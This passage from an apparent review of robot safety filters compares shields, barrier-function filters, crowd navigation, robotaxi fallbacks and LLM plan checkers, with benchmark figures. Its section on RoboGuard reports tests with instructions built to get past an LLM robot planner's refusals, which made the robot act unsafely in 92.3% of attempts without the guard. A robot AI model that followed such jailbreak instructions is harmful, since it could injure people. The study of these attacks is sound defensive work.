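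Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 480 simulated scenarios of 1,000 steps for each way of controlling the robot. Without the shield, the robot broke a rule 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when a language model planned them. With the shield, it never broke a rule. The method guarantees this as long as the readings are correct, and the simulator supplied them directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the shield would perform on a robot with noisy sensors.

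The clearest sign of a drawback comes from a test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are". The shield intervened at an average rate of 7%, and average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. If that rate is a share of control steps, the shield intervened about 11,000 times, although the unshielded robot had behaved unsafely only 123 times over the same number of steps. These figures do not show how many interventions were needless, because one unsafe episode can last many steps and a shield sometimes has to act before the robot breaks a rule.

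Much of the slowdown must have occurred in steps that the shield left alone, perhaps because the robot resumed from a slower gait. The shield changed 7% of steps, and even if every intervention had cut the speed from level 15 to zero, the average would have fallen by only about one level. It fell by almost four. Since these commands set no destination and the study did not measure task completion, we cannot say how much the slowdown would have reduced the work done.

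The team also had a second language model explain each correction to the planner. In longer runs, this lowered repeated unsafe proposals from an average of 42 per robot type to 17, so the shield had less to override.

### An open bag of sweets

Temporal-logic rules need quantities that someone can write down, and nobody has a formula for when a bag is about to spill. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot learn the boundary between safe states and spills from camera images, and compared a switching filter with a smooth one. The robot arm had to pick up an open bag of small sweets using a diffusion policy, a network that produces motions by gradually refining random noise. The team trained this policy on both careful and careless demonstrations so that it would sometimes spill.

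People labelled images according to whether the sweets had spilled. A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, compressed each image into a latent state *z*, a list of numbers. The team used the labels and the world model to train a function *Q*(*z*, *u*), which estimates how far the robot can stay from a spill if it takes action *u* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The fallback is a second policy, trained to choose the action *u*_safe with the highest *Q*.

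The switching filter evaluates only the policy's proposal. It passes the proposal if *Q*(*z*, *u*) is at least a small threshold ε, and otherwise executes *u*_safe. The smooth filter, LatentCBF, considers many actions and picks the one closest to the proposal among those that satisfy

*Q*(*z*, *u*) − ε ≥ ρ ( *Q*(*z*, *u*_safe) − ε )

With ρ = 0.85, an action may give up at most 15% of the safety margin that the best action would preserve, so the filter intervenes early, like a CBF with a low α.

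The team ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The table below shows the percentage of trials that ended in a spill, a stall or a successful lift.

| Policy's usual behaviour from this position | No filter | Switching filter | Smooth filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Safe | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Varied | 85 / 0 / 15 | 0 / 95 / 5 | 0 / 60 / 40 |
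| All trials | 62 / 0 / 38 | 0 / 62 / 38 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

The switching filter replaced spills with stalls and left the success rate unchanged. Few of these stalls can have been false stops, because the same policy mostly spilled the sweets without a filter, and the filter did no harm where the policy was already safe. The filter correctly rejected the policy's action, but the action it substituted did not help the robot lift the bag.

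In a second test, the team made the arm perform a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets. Under the switching filter, the arm barely moved in any direction. The smooth filter removed the upward part of the motion and let the arm slide the bag along the table. However, 60% of the smooth filter's trials from the varied position still stalled. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to corrections that sometimes took the policy into situations its training had not covered.

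The smooth filter only worked after two changes to the training. A network trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same score to all safe states and then drops abruptly at the boundary, so the filter cannot tell a slightly risky action from a safe one until it is too late to bend the motion. The team proved a bound that explains how to avoid this. Let *L*_ℓ be the steepest slope of the function learned from the labels, *L*_V that of the resulting safety value, *L*_f the factor by which the robot's motion can amplify small differences between states, and γ < 1 the weight on the future. If γ*L*_f < 1, then

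*L*_V ≤ *L*_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ*L*_f) }

Making the first function less steep therefore limits how steep the safety value can be. The team added a penalty on steep slopes, which needed no extra labels. Without it, the smooth filter stalled in 62% of trials, the same rate as the switching filter. The team also trained *Q* on the task policy's motions as well as the fallback's. When they left out the task policy's motions, the arm moved erratically in the lifting test and spilled in 20% of trials.

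A smooth filter also has to search a seven-dimensional space for the arm's replacement action. Predicting the result of each candidate with the world model took 41 milliseconds for 10 candidates and 115 milliseconds for 30, so a policy that acts twenty times a second could consider only about a dozen. Fifty candidates exceeded the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Evaluating *Q* directly, without predicting the next state, let the filter check 7,600 candidates in under 10 milliseconds. The drawback of this faster method is that safety depends entirely on a learned estimate, with no formal guarantee.

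### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot may also stop because its planner rejects every way forward. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains how growing uncertainty can cause it. A standard predictor, the Kalman filter, represents uncertainty about a person's position and speed by a matrix Σ. Until a new observation arrives, each prediction step changes it to

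Σ_next = *A*Σ*A*ᵀ + *FWF*ᵀ

*A* is the assumed motion, which stretches the existing uncertainty, and the second term adds new uncertainty because people change speed unpredictably. If a person's sideways speed changes each second by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the standard deviation of their predicted sideways position is 0.3 metres after one second and 1.6 metres after four. A planner that avoids everything within two standard deviations treats a strip 6.6 metres wide as occupied after four seconds, so one person can block a whole corridor.

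Better forecasts help, but Trautman shows that even perfect ones do not solve the problem. If the planner knows every person's future path and treats these paths as fixed, the robot has to fit through the space left over. Each additional person takes up some of that space, so the best remaining path gets worse as the crowd grows, and uncertainty about where people will go blocks even more space. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, the planner sends the robot around the whole group, although they would have moved apart to let it through.

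Trautman's remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. Let *f*_R be the robot's path, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ the people's paths, and *z* the observations so far. The model is

*p*(*f*_R, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ | *z*) ∝ ψ(*f*_R, *f*₁, …, *f*ₙ) · *p*(*f*_R | *z*) · *p*(*f*₁ | *z*) ⋯ *p*(*f*ₙ | *z*)

The factor ψ is small whenever two paths come close to each other at the same time, so in the most probable combination of paths everyone, including the robot, makes a little room. A planner that simply assumed people would give way would make the robot dangerously pushy. The joint model instead gives less and less weight to the assumption of cooperation as the robot observes that someone is not yielding, and the robot then goes around that person.

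Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a university dining hall at lunchtime. At close to one person per square metre, the most developed version of the method performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to avoid everyone.

Some planners assume only a maximum speed for each person instead of forecasting how they will move. If that speed is 1.5 m/s, a person could be anywhere within three metres after two seconds, and the planner guards against every one of those positions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes this worst-case reasoning as a known cause of robots freezing in dense crowds.

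Caution can be worthwhile despite the delays it causes. Mundane (2026), in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation*, simulated a robot that had 20 seconds to reach a goal 14 metres away. One planner treated pedestrians as fixed at their current positions, while a more cautious one predicted their motion and penalized paths that crossed in front of them. The cautious planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but its share of timeouts rose from 7% with one pedestrian to 22% with four and 59% with seven. It still reached the goal more often than the simpler planner at every crowd size. With seven pedestrians, it succeeded in 41% of trials against 18% for the simpler planner, which collided in the other 82%. The cautious planner's average path in that crowd was almost 19 metres long, so many of its timeouts probably came from detours rather than standing still.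 The simulated pedestrians also never made way for the robot, which rules out the cooperation that Trautman found so important.

### Machines that cannot simply switch off

The international machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power, and making a controlled stop with the power left on. A bolted-down arm can usually use any of them, because brakes in its joints hold it in place. If a walking robot loses power while standing, it falls, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. Leaving the power on keeps it upright, but then the safety of everyone nearby depends on the balance software working.

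heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that stationary machines had established safety standards when robots that balance dynamically still had none. Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged warehouse robot Digit, has so far relied on separation. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, every humanoid it has deployed works behind physical barriers, because its motion and stability could endanger people. The barriers avoid the problem of how to stop near a person, but they also rule out any job that requires sharing a floor with people.

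Agility designed its fifth-generation robot to work in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. In an interview in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the company says that a robot that meets someone in an aisle has to recognize that the obstacle is a person and not a pillar, and then power off parts of itself so that it cannot endanger them. A two-legged robot can do this safely only from a posture it can hold without power, so it might have to kneel or sit down first. That takes time, so the monitor has to trigger the fallback while the person is still some way off.

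At that distance, most people will just be walking past. If kneeling and standing up again took 20 seconds, and 30 people an hour came close enough to make the robot kneel, it would lose ten minutes of every hour. A robot that could lower itself faster could wait longer and would react to fewer passers-by.

Even for an arm, the right fallback depends on the task. An empty gripper can stop anywhere, but one holding a hot pan should put it down first. Designers therefore have to specify a safe resting state for each stage of a job and make sure the robot can reach it. If the objects around it are stationary, an arm can also brake along the path its policy had already planned, so that the policy can continue from where the arm stops.

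### Waiting for permission in San Francisco

The best-documented case of a cautious fallback failing at scale occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests surged, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

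Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars wait until someone answers their request, which normally happens quickly. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume, and at 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops for traffic and other reasons, so we cannot read it as a count of unanswered requests.

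*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. At least one incident, in which firefighters had to move a car near the burning substation, happened in the early afternoon, well before the surge in requests.

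Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one uncertain car, but it depends on a remote worker being available, and a blackout makes many cars uncertain at once. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. A state that is recoverable when workers are available can therefore become unrecoverable during a blackout, even if nothing about the car has changed.

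Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer of them. The company evidently considers some of the confirmations unnecessary, but it has not said how many. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a later city hearing Waymo apologized for the disruption and agreed with officials that it relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

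Robotaxis can also be less cautious than unusual traffic situations require. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

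## Task success with and without a safety filter

A filter's corrections can take a robot into situations that its policy's training didn't cover, so a task may fail even though every correction was justified. Hu and colleagues call this safety-induced distribution shift. A filter can also raise the success rate by preventing many of the collisions that ruin tasks. Published results therefore range from large gains in success to almost complete failure.

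### How a justified correction can ruin a task

Suppose people demonstrated putting a bowl on a plate and always carried it 10 to 20 cm above the table. In use, a milk carton stands in the way, and the filter lifts the robot's hand to 35 cm. The wrist camera now shows the table from a height that appears nowhere in the training data. The network still outputs a motion, as it does for any image, but its training gives no reason to expect that motion to be a good one. The hand may hover, or it may drift higher and make the next image even less like the training data. Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS. The arm cleared the obstacle but reached heights that were rare in the training data, and it sometimes moved erratically and never got back to its goal.

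Training keeps the policy's average error small over the states in the demonstrations, which have distribution *p*_demo. A filtered robot visits states from a different distribution, *p*_filter. A small average error under *p*_demo does not limit the error in states that occur only under *p*_filter.

The filter's corrections should reduce task success more on longer tasks. If the policy recovers from each correction independently with probability *r*, it recovers from all *k* corrections with probability *r*^*k*. With *r* = 0.9, that is 90% for one correction and 59% for five. Real corrections are not independent, but a robot that has to pass the same obstacle several times has more chances to fail.

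The net effect on success is a difference between two groups of trials:

change in success = share of trials rescued − share of trials lost

A filter can rescue a trial that would otherwise have failed, usually after a collision, or lose one that would otherwise have succeeded. Losing a trial is not always a bad outcome, because the unfiltered robot may have broken something while completing the task. Fan and colleagues compared a group of policies on the household tasks of RoboCasa-365, where their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%. For each policy, between 45.5% and 47.5% of the successes included a safety violation. A filter that turned all of these into harmless failures would nearly halve the success rate, even if it never stopped a robot unnecessarily.

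### AEGIS on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in LIBERO, an older benchmark in which the robot arm rarely comes near an obstacle. They made two versions of each task, one with an obstacle close to the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's path. Each of the 32 scenarios runs 50 times with varied object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes. Episodes continue after a collision.

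The team ran π0.5 with and without AEGIS, and in both cases the policy could move and rotate the hand. The last column gives the average episode length, including episodes that ran out of time.

| Tasks | Collision-free, without → with AEGIS | Success | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% | 200 → 195 |
| Varied command | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% | 200 → 166 |
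| Varied target object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% | 224 → 214 |
| Several steps | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% | 421 → 455 |
| All | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 261 → 258 |

On three of the four groups, the filter made the robot both safer and more successful. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered policy often knocks over an obstacle, which then covers the object the robot is supposed to pick up. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results by scenario for a version of the test in which the hand could move but not rotate. In two scenarios with an obstacle near the target object, the unfiltered policy collided in every trial and succeeded in 6% and 0% of them. With AEGIS, it succeeded in 92% and 74%. These two scenarios account for three quarters of the gain on tasks with varied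 target objects, so the average benefit of a filter depends heavily on how many such scenes a benchmark contains.

On multi-step tasks, success fell by eight percentage points. Each configuration had 400 trials. If we treat them as independent, the drop has a 95% margin of about seven points either way, so it could be small. But other teams have since run AEGIS on the same benchmark with the same policy. In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) did so to test their own filter. Wilkinson and colleagues did the same, as did Agarwal.

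| Run of AEGIS | Success on all tasks, without → with | Success on tasks with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, no rotation | 50.9% → 68.1% | 35.8% → 43.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, full motion | 57.8% → 67.5% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 49.1% → 68.1% | 39.5% → 45.0% |
| Zhen and colleagues | 58.6% → 62.3% | 56.3% → 34.0% |
| Agarwal | 60.0% → 64.9% | – |

Overall success rose every time, by between 4 and 19 percentage points. On the long tasks, it rose where the unfiltered policy succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials and fell where it succeeded in more than half. When a policy is weak, a filter can prevent many failures and has few successes to disrupt. Part of the pattern is a statistical effect, since any filter compares well with a baseline that is low by chance. One result is a partial exception. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues,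 2026) used a stand-in for AEGIS as a baseline for its attention-guided filter, and the stand-in changed success on the long tasks by less than two points, although the unfiltered policy succeeded in more than half of them.

The baselines differ partly because the teams changed the test. Preventing the hand from rotating lowered the unfiltered policy's success on long tasks from 54.3% to 35.8%. Wilkinson and colleagues adjusted the criteria for success and ran all controllers at 100 steps per second instead of 20. The filter therefore does reduce success on long tasks in some set-ups, but the eight-point loss does not hold across all of them.

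Even where AEGIS lowers success, it may raise safe success. In Wilkinson and colleagues' run, safe success on the long tasks rose from 13.2% to 26.0%. In Zhen and colleagues' run, it rose from 20.0% to 26.5%, although total success fell by 22 points. Most of the successes lost in that run had involved a collision.

### Why collisions remain

AEGIS has a mathematical guarantee, yet 31% of its trials with full motion contained a collision. The guarantee covers only the hand and one obstacle, and it holds only if the two fitted ellipsoids fully enclose them. Hu and colleagues name several ways this can fail. The vision-language model may pick the wrong obstacle, or the detector may get the obstacle's position wrong. The software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre before fitting the ellipsoid. This removes stray measurements but can also remove real parts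 of the object, such as the neck of a bottle.

The later runs help separate these causes. Wilkinson and colleagues gave AEGIS the correct obstacle names from the simulator, and 73.0% of trials were collision-free, only slightly more than in the original test. Zhen and colleagues also supplied the correct name and then replaced the detector with a better one, which raised the share of trials without a violation from 70.9% to 72.9%. Filters that guard the whole arm against every obstacle reach more than 90%, so most of the remaining collisions probably involve parts of the arm or objects that AEGIS was not set up to protect.

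These collisions make it harder to estimate how much the filter reduces task success. If a robot bends its path to avoid one carton and then hits another with its elbow, either the detour or the collision may have caused it to fail.

### Comparing filters at similar levels of safety

A filter that prevents fewer collisions also interferes less, so it may have a higher success rate only because it protects less. Zhen and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, testing every filter with the same π0.5 network and the same 1,600 starting positions. They counted a violation if the robot moved an object more than one centimetre when the task did not require touching that object.

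| What the filter guards | No violation | Safe success | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.3% | 19.0% | 58.6% |
| Hand, against one obstacle; ellipsoids | 72.9% | 55.6% | 63.7% |
| Hand, against all obstacles; ellipsoids | 82.8% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Hand and held object, against all obstacles; fitted shapes | 68.4% | 47.0% | 64.5% |
| Whole arm and held object, against all obstacles; fitted shapes | 97.4% | 59.4% | 60.1% |

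Extending the ellipsoid filter from one obstacle to all of them prevented violations in another 10% of trials but lowered success by 13 points. Replacing the ellipsoids with closer-fitting shapes recovered that success, but violations rose above their original level. The empty space inside the ellipsoids had evidently protected parts of the arm that the filter did not model, by keeping the arm farther from obstacles. The full filter, which also modelled the whole arm, left only 2.6% of trials with a violation, and total success was slightly higher than without any filter.

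An oversized shape may therefore seem needlessly cautious even though it compensates for a gap in the model. If engineers shrink the shape without closing that gap, the success rate will recover, but the collisions will also return.

On tasks with a varied command, however, the same filter reached a total success rate of 58%, while the ellipsoid filter that guarded only the hand against one obstacle reached 85%. The whole-arm filter was safer, with 98.0% of trials free of violations against 86.3%, so the added protection might explain some of the difference in success. Wilkinson and colleagues' results make that explanation less likely. In their test, AEGIS and the whole-arm filter VLPSA were about equally safe on these tasks, with 88.2% and 86.8% of trials free of collisions, but AEGIS succeeded in 85.2% and VLPSA in 57.8%. Two independently built whole-arm filters thus had success rates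 about 27 percentage points below that of a simpler filter on the same tasks. These tasks include opening a drawer and putting a bowl on a cabinet, so the arm has to work close to furniture. Guarding more of the scene might block necessary motions there, but neither team tested this explanation.

English and colleagues kept what the correction protects the same but changed when it happens. π0.5 produces ten future actions at a time by refining random noise in ten rounds. AEGIS corrects the finished action, whereas English and colleagues correct all ten actions after each round. Their software applies a discrete-step CBF to the whole sequence, looking for the smallest change that lets each action use up at most 90% of the predicted remaining clearance. The network then continues from the corrected actions and can adapt the rest of the motion to them. A detour can also begin well before the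 hand reaches the obstacle.

On tasks with several steps, this method succeeded in 76.8% of trials and AEGIS in 43.8%, with similar shares of collision-free trials (82.5% and 79.6%). We would expect this result if late corrections push the policy into unfamiliar states, but the experiment changed several things at once. The new method looks ten actions ahead and receives exact obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS has to estimate them from images. The AEGIS figures also come from runs in which the hand could not rotate. If the robot in the new test could rotate its hand, that would explain part of the gap. On tasks with a varied target object, the new method's episodes averaged 306 steps, so some ran past the 300-step limit Hu and colleagues set for AEGIS. Extra time is a less likely explanation for the long tasks, where the average of 500 steps was below the original limit of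 550.

### Braking along the intended path

Another way to avoid unfamiliar states is to keep the robot on the policy's path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) developed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. PACS changes only how fast the robot moves along that path. If a person reaches across the table, the arm slows down or stops, then continues once the person's hand is gone.

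PACS first turns the policy's next few actions into a smooth trajectory that respects the limits of the joints. At every safety check, up to a thousand times a second, it then builds a trial trajectory with two parts: a short stretch of the intended motion, followed by braking to a standstill on the same path. It computes the space *C*_robot(*t*) that the arm could occupy at each moment *t* of this trajectory, allowing for tracking errors. It also computes the space *C*_person(*t*) that the person could reach by then, given limits on human speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement error. The trajectory passes if, at every moment until the robot has stopped,

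*C*_robot(*t*) ∩ *C*_person(*t*) = ∅ or *E*(*t*) ≤ *E*_safe

where *E*(*t*) is the robot's kinetic energy. If it passes, the robot carries out the short stretch of intended motion. Otherwise, as in black-box Simplex, it brakes along the last trajectory that passed. There is always such a trajectory as long as the robot starts from a safe state, so the robot can stop safely at any time.

For tasks that allow no contact, *E*_safe is zero, so the robot must stop before anyone could touch it. When a person hands the robot a block, PACS allows up to 0.265 joules in a free collision with the hand. If the moving part of the arm acts like a mass of 2 kg, it can move at up to about half a metre per second. For a fork near someone's face, the limit is 0.001 joules, or about 3 cm per second for the same mass.

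The check uses a worst-case assumption about the person, as do some of the planners that freeze in crowds. The assumption restricts the robot much less here because it only has to cover the time the arm needs to stop. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² stops in a tenth of a second, after 2.5 cm. A hand approaching at 2 m/s covers 20 cm in that time, so the arm can keep moving until the hand is about 22 cm away, ignoring delays and measurement errors.

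Stopping could itself be unfamiliar to a policy trained only on uninterrupted motion. In their tests on a real robot, Römer and colleagues avoided this by giving the policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds. A paused robot then produces the same input as one moving through the same position, apart from the person in the picture.

They first tested PACS in simulation on three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. A ball moved across the table in preset patterns. The robot used a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Each entry in the results table is the success rate over 100 trials.

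| Control method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS controller with stops switched off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |
| CBF filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The second row, which shows the same controller without safety stops, is the right baseline for PACS. PACS commands joint angles, while the original controller moves the hand directly, and converting between the two lowered task success by 21 points even without safety stops. Caution therefore seems to make PACS fail in about a fifth of all trials when it is compared with the original controller, but PACS succeeds almost as often as the same controller without stops.

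The largest gap in task success is between PACS and the CBF filter, at up to 68 percentage points. On a real arm, the gap was 37 points. The robot had to put two red blocks into a box while a person took three green ones from the same table. It succeeded in 13 of 30 trials (43%) with the CBF filter and 24 of 30 (80%) with PACS. Without a filter, it succeeded in 77% of trials, but every trial included a safety violation.

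Römer and colleagues also plotted where the hand went, which is more direct evidence of distribution shift than success rates. With PACS, the hand slowed down near the person but stayed in the region that the demonstrations covered. The CBF filter often pushed it outside that region, and the policy then usually took several seconds to recover, if it recovered at all.

PACS only works if the obstacle eventually moves away. When a milk carton stands on the intended path, the arm stops in front of it and waits, because PACS cannot plan a way around. Römer and colleagues designed it for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work. This would severely limit PACS on SafeLIBERO, where the obstacles don't move. In Zhen and colleagues' test, the unfiltered policy completed only 19% of trials without a violation. A robot that can only brake could complete few others, unless the policy happened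 to propose a clear path while it waited.

### Policies that fail safely without a filter

Policies with no filter also fail without hitting anything. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight VLAs without a runtime filter, after training each on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A motion planner generated the demonstrations from a few key positions chosen by a person, and people then screened them.

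The benchmark ends an episode at the first safety violation and counts it as a failure, so its success rate includes only safe successes. Averaged over all 60 physical tasks, this rate ranged from 8% for OpenVLA to 64% for π0.5. On the tasks that required the robot to avoid obstacles on a table or objects in a person's hand, no policy averaged more than 60%.

Collisions caused few of these failures. On the easiest tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 58.0% of trials and collided in 2.7%, so about 39% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe arms that halted too cautiously, moved back and forth until time ran out, or got stuck in positions where they could hardly move. Others picked up the wrong object without touching anything else.

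In Zhen and colleagues' test without a filter, 38% of trials ended safely but without success, compared with 39% for π0.5 on SafeLIBERO with VLPSA, a whole-arm filter. The tasks and training differ, so the similarity does not prove that filters do not reduce task success, but it does show that such failures are common without a filter too.

On the most difficult tasks with hand-held obstacles, a conventional motion planner with complete information about the scene succeeded in 87.0% of trials and never collided. π0.5, trained on 500 demonstrations per task, succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10.0%. Most of these scenes therefore have a safe solution that π0.5 often does not find, though some of the tasks may be hard for any robot. With only 50 demonstrations per task, π0.5 still succeeded in 48.9% of trials and collided in 12.7%, so more demonstrations of the same kind closed little of the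 gap. Huang and colleagues instead vary the kind of demonstration, so that training covers states in which a filter might leave the robot.

Cui and colleagues tested whether training a policy to avoid obstacles also teaches it to take detours when nothing is in the way. They removed all obstacles from the tabletop scenes, a situation that never occurred in training, and π0.5 moved straight to its target.

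### Why the results differ so much

In one study, the CBF filter AEGIS raised success from 57.8% to 67.5%, but in the PACS study, success with a CBF filter was 4%. The difference may be partly due to the obstacles, which were stationary in the first study and moving in the second. A robot that steers around a moving object may have to keep retreating from it, whereas one that waits can continue afterwards. But moving obstacles alone do not explain a success rate of 4%. When Agarwal tested π0.5 near hazards that moved in most of the conditions, success averaged 62.9% without a filter, 62.6% with AEGIS and 65.2% with OSCBF, a CBF filter that guards the whole arm.

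The policies may matter more. Römer and colleagues used small diffusion policies trained on 50 to 200 demonstrations of a single task. π0.5 was trained on a much broader range of data before being adapted to these tasks, so it is more likely to still act sensibly after a ten-centimetre push. One of Agarwal's tests fits this explanation. To save computing power, Agarwal shortened the policy's input and halved the number of times it refines its actions. In the condition with the largest hazard movement, this made no significant difference to the unfiltered robot but lowered the filtered robot's success by 4.2 points. Corrections seem to demand more of a policy than undisturbed work does. Running one CBF filter with both kinds of policy in the same scenes would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

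The number of corrections a filter makes is a poor predictor of how much task success falls. Agarwal's filter altered about a quarter of all control steps and barely changed overall success. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares two filters learned from images, one trained for a single safety rule and one that receives its rule in words. On one task, both had an intervention rate of about 18%, but the robot succeeded in 54% of scenes with the first and 40% with the second. The test used only 50 scenes, so the difference could be due to chance. Collisions still occurred in about half of the scenes with each filter, so a filter can intervene often and still provide little protection.

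The choice of baseline also affects the size of the reported gains. Most of these comparisons come from teams that tested their own filter against a competing one. Römer and colleagues took their baseline CBF filter from an earlier food-preparation system and report only one version of it. A different α or a smaller margin might have done much better than 4%, and the same approach did reach 43% on the real arm. Agarwal reports using OSCBF with its published settings and no tuning. OSCBF's model of the robot did not cover the tips of the open fingers, and in the condition with the largest hazard movement, OSCBF had collisions in 31.7% of trials, compared with 22.4% for Agarwal's filter. When Agarwal enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of an ellipsoid, OSCBF's collisions fell to 25.8%, and the two filters no longer differed significantly in collisions, success or safe success.

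## False stops by plan checkers and failure detectors

When a motion filter errs, it alters or slows a movement that was already safe, and the robot may still finish its task. Plan checkers and failure detectors refuse a whole step or halt the policy, so a single mistake can make the whole task fail. They also lack a measure as concrete as distance, and most rely on a language model's assessment of a plan or on how unusual a scene looks. Researchers can only find out how often they stop a robot needlessly by running them on many safe tasks and counting the stops.

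### Rules fitted to the scene

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a plan checker tested on a wheeled robot that explores buildings and their surroundings. Engineers give RoboGuard a few general rules in ordinary language. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The robot keeps a map of the regions it can reach, the routes between them and the objects in each. A language model that never sees the user's instruction turns the rules and the map into temporal-logic constraints for that scene. For example, if the map shows a chemical spill in one region, the constraint might be that the robot never goes there.

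Ordinary software then converts the proposed plan into a sequence of actions and checks it against the constraints. If the plan satisfies them, it passes unchanged; otherwise the software replaces it with one that does. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot always ends up with a plan that satisfies the constraints, but the proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are sensible. If the language model rules out a harmless corridor, RoboGuard will still keep the robot out of it.

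Because RoboGuard ties its constraints to the map, it avoids some needless ones. In one test with a harmful instruction aimed at a person, the map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. It added a constraint only after a person appeared on the map.

Most of the tests used instructions designed to get around the planner's own refusals. With the most effective of these, the robot behaved unsafely in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without RoboGuard, but there were only ten, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area. A checker that wrongly rejects a quarter of safe tasks would still have a 6% chance of approving all ten.

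The team also ran RoboGuard without letting its language model reason step by step. Unsafe behaviour rose from 4.3% to 12.8% of attempts because the model left out some constraints and got others wrong. A wrong constraint can also block a safe plan, but Ravichandran and colleagues report results for this version only on unsafe tasks.

### Safety tests written as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a checker for simulated household robots that choose one action at a time. Some actions are dangerous only in certain scenes, such as switching on a microwave with a fork inside. Before each action, a vision-language model lists the visible objects and properties such as sharpness, retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory, and writes short tests in Python. If any test finds a danger, the checker blocks the action.

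Other dangers depend on the order of actions. At the start of a task, the model generates rules such as "turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on". If the robot breaks one, the software inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. Such a correction adds one step, whereas wrongly blocking an action may end the task.

A single positive test blocks an action, so adding tests can only increase the number of blocked actions. The memory may also make the checker more cautious. It gives extra weight to dangerous cases so that the far more numerous harmless ones don't crowd them out, so the model is shown a higher proportion of dangerous cases than the robot encounters.

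The study compared RoboSafe with four other checkers on the same safe and unsafe household tasks. ThinkSafe has a model judge the harm in each action, AgentSpec applies handwritten rules, and Poex adds safety rules to the robot's prompt. GuardAgent was designed for software agents that do office work or answer medical queries. The figures below are averages over three planning methods.

| Checker | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks carried out |
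|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 84.1% |
| AgentSpec | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| RoboSafe | 89.0% | 4.8% |
| GuardAgent | 53.9% | 54.2% |
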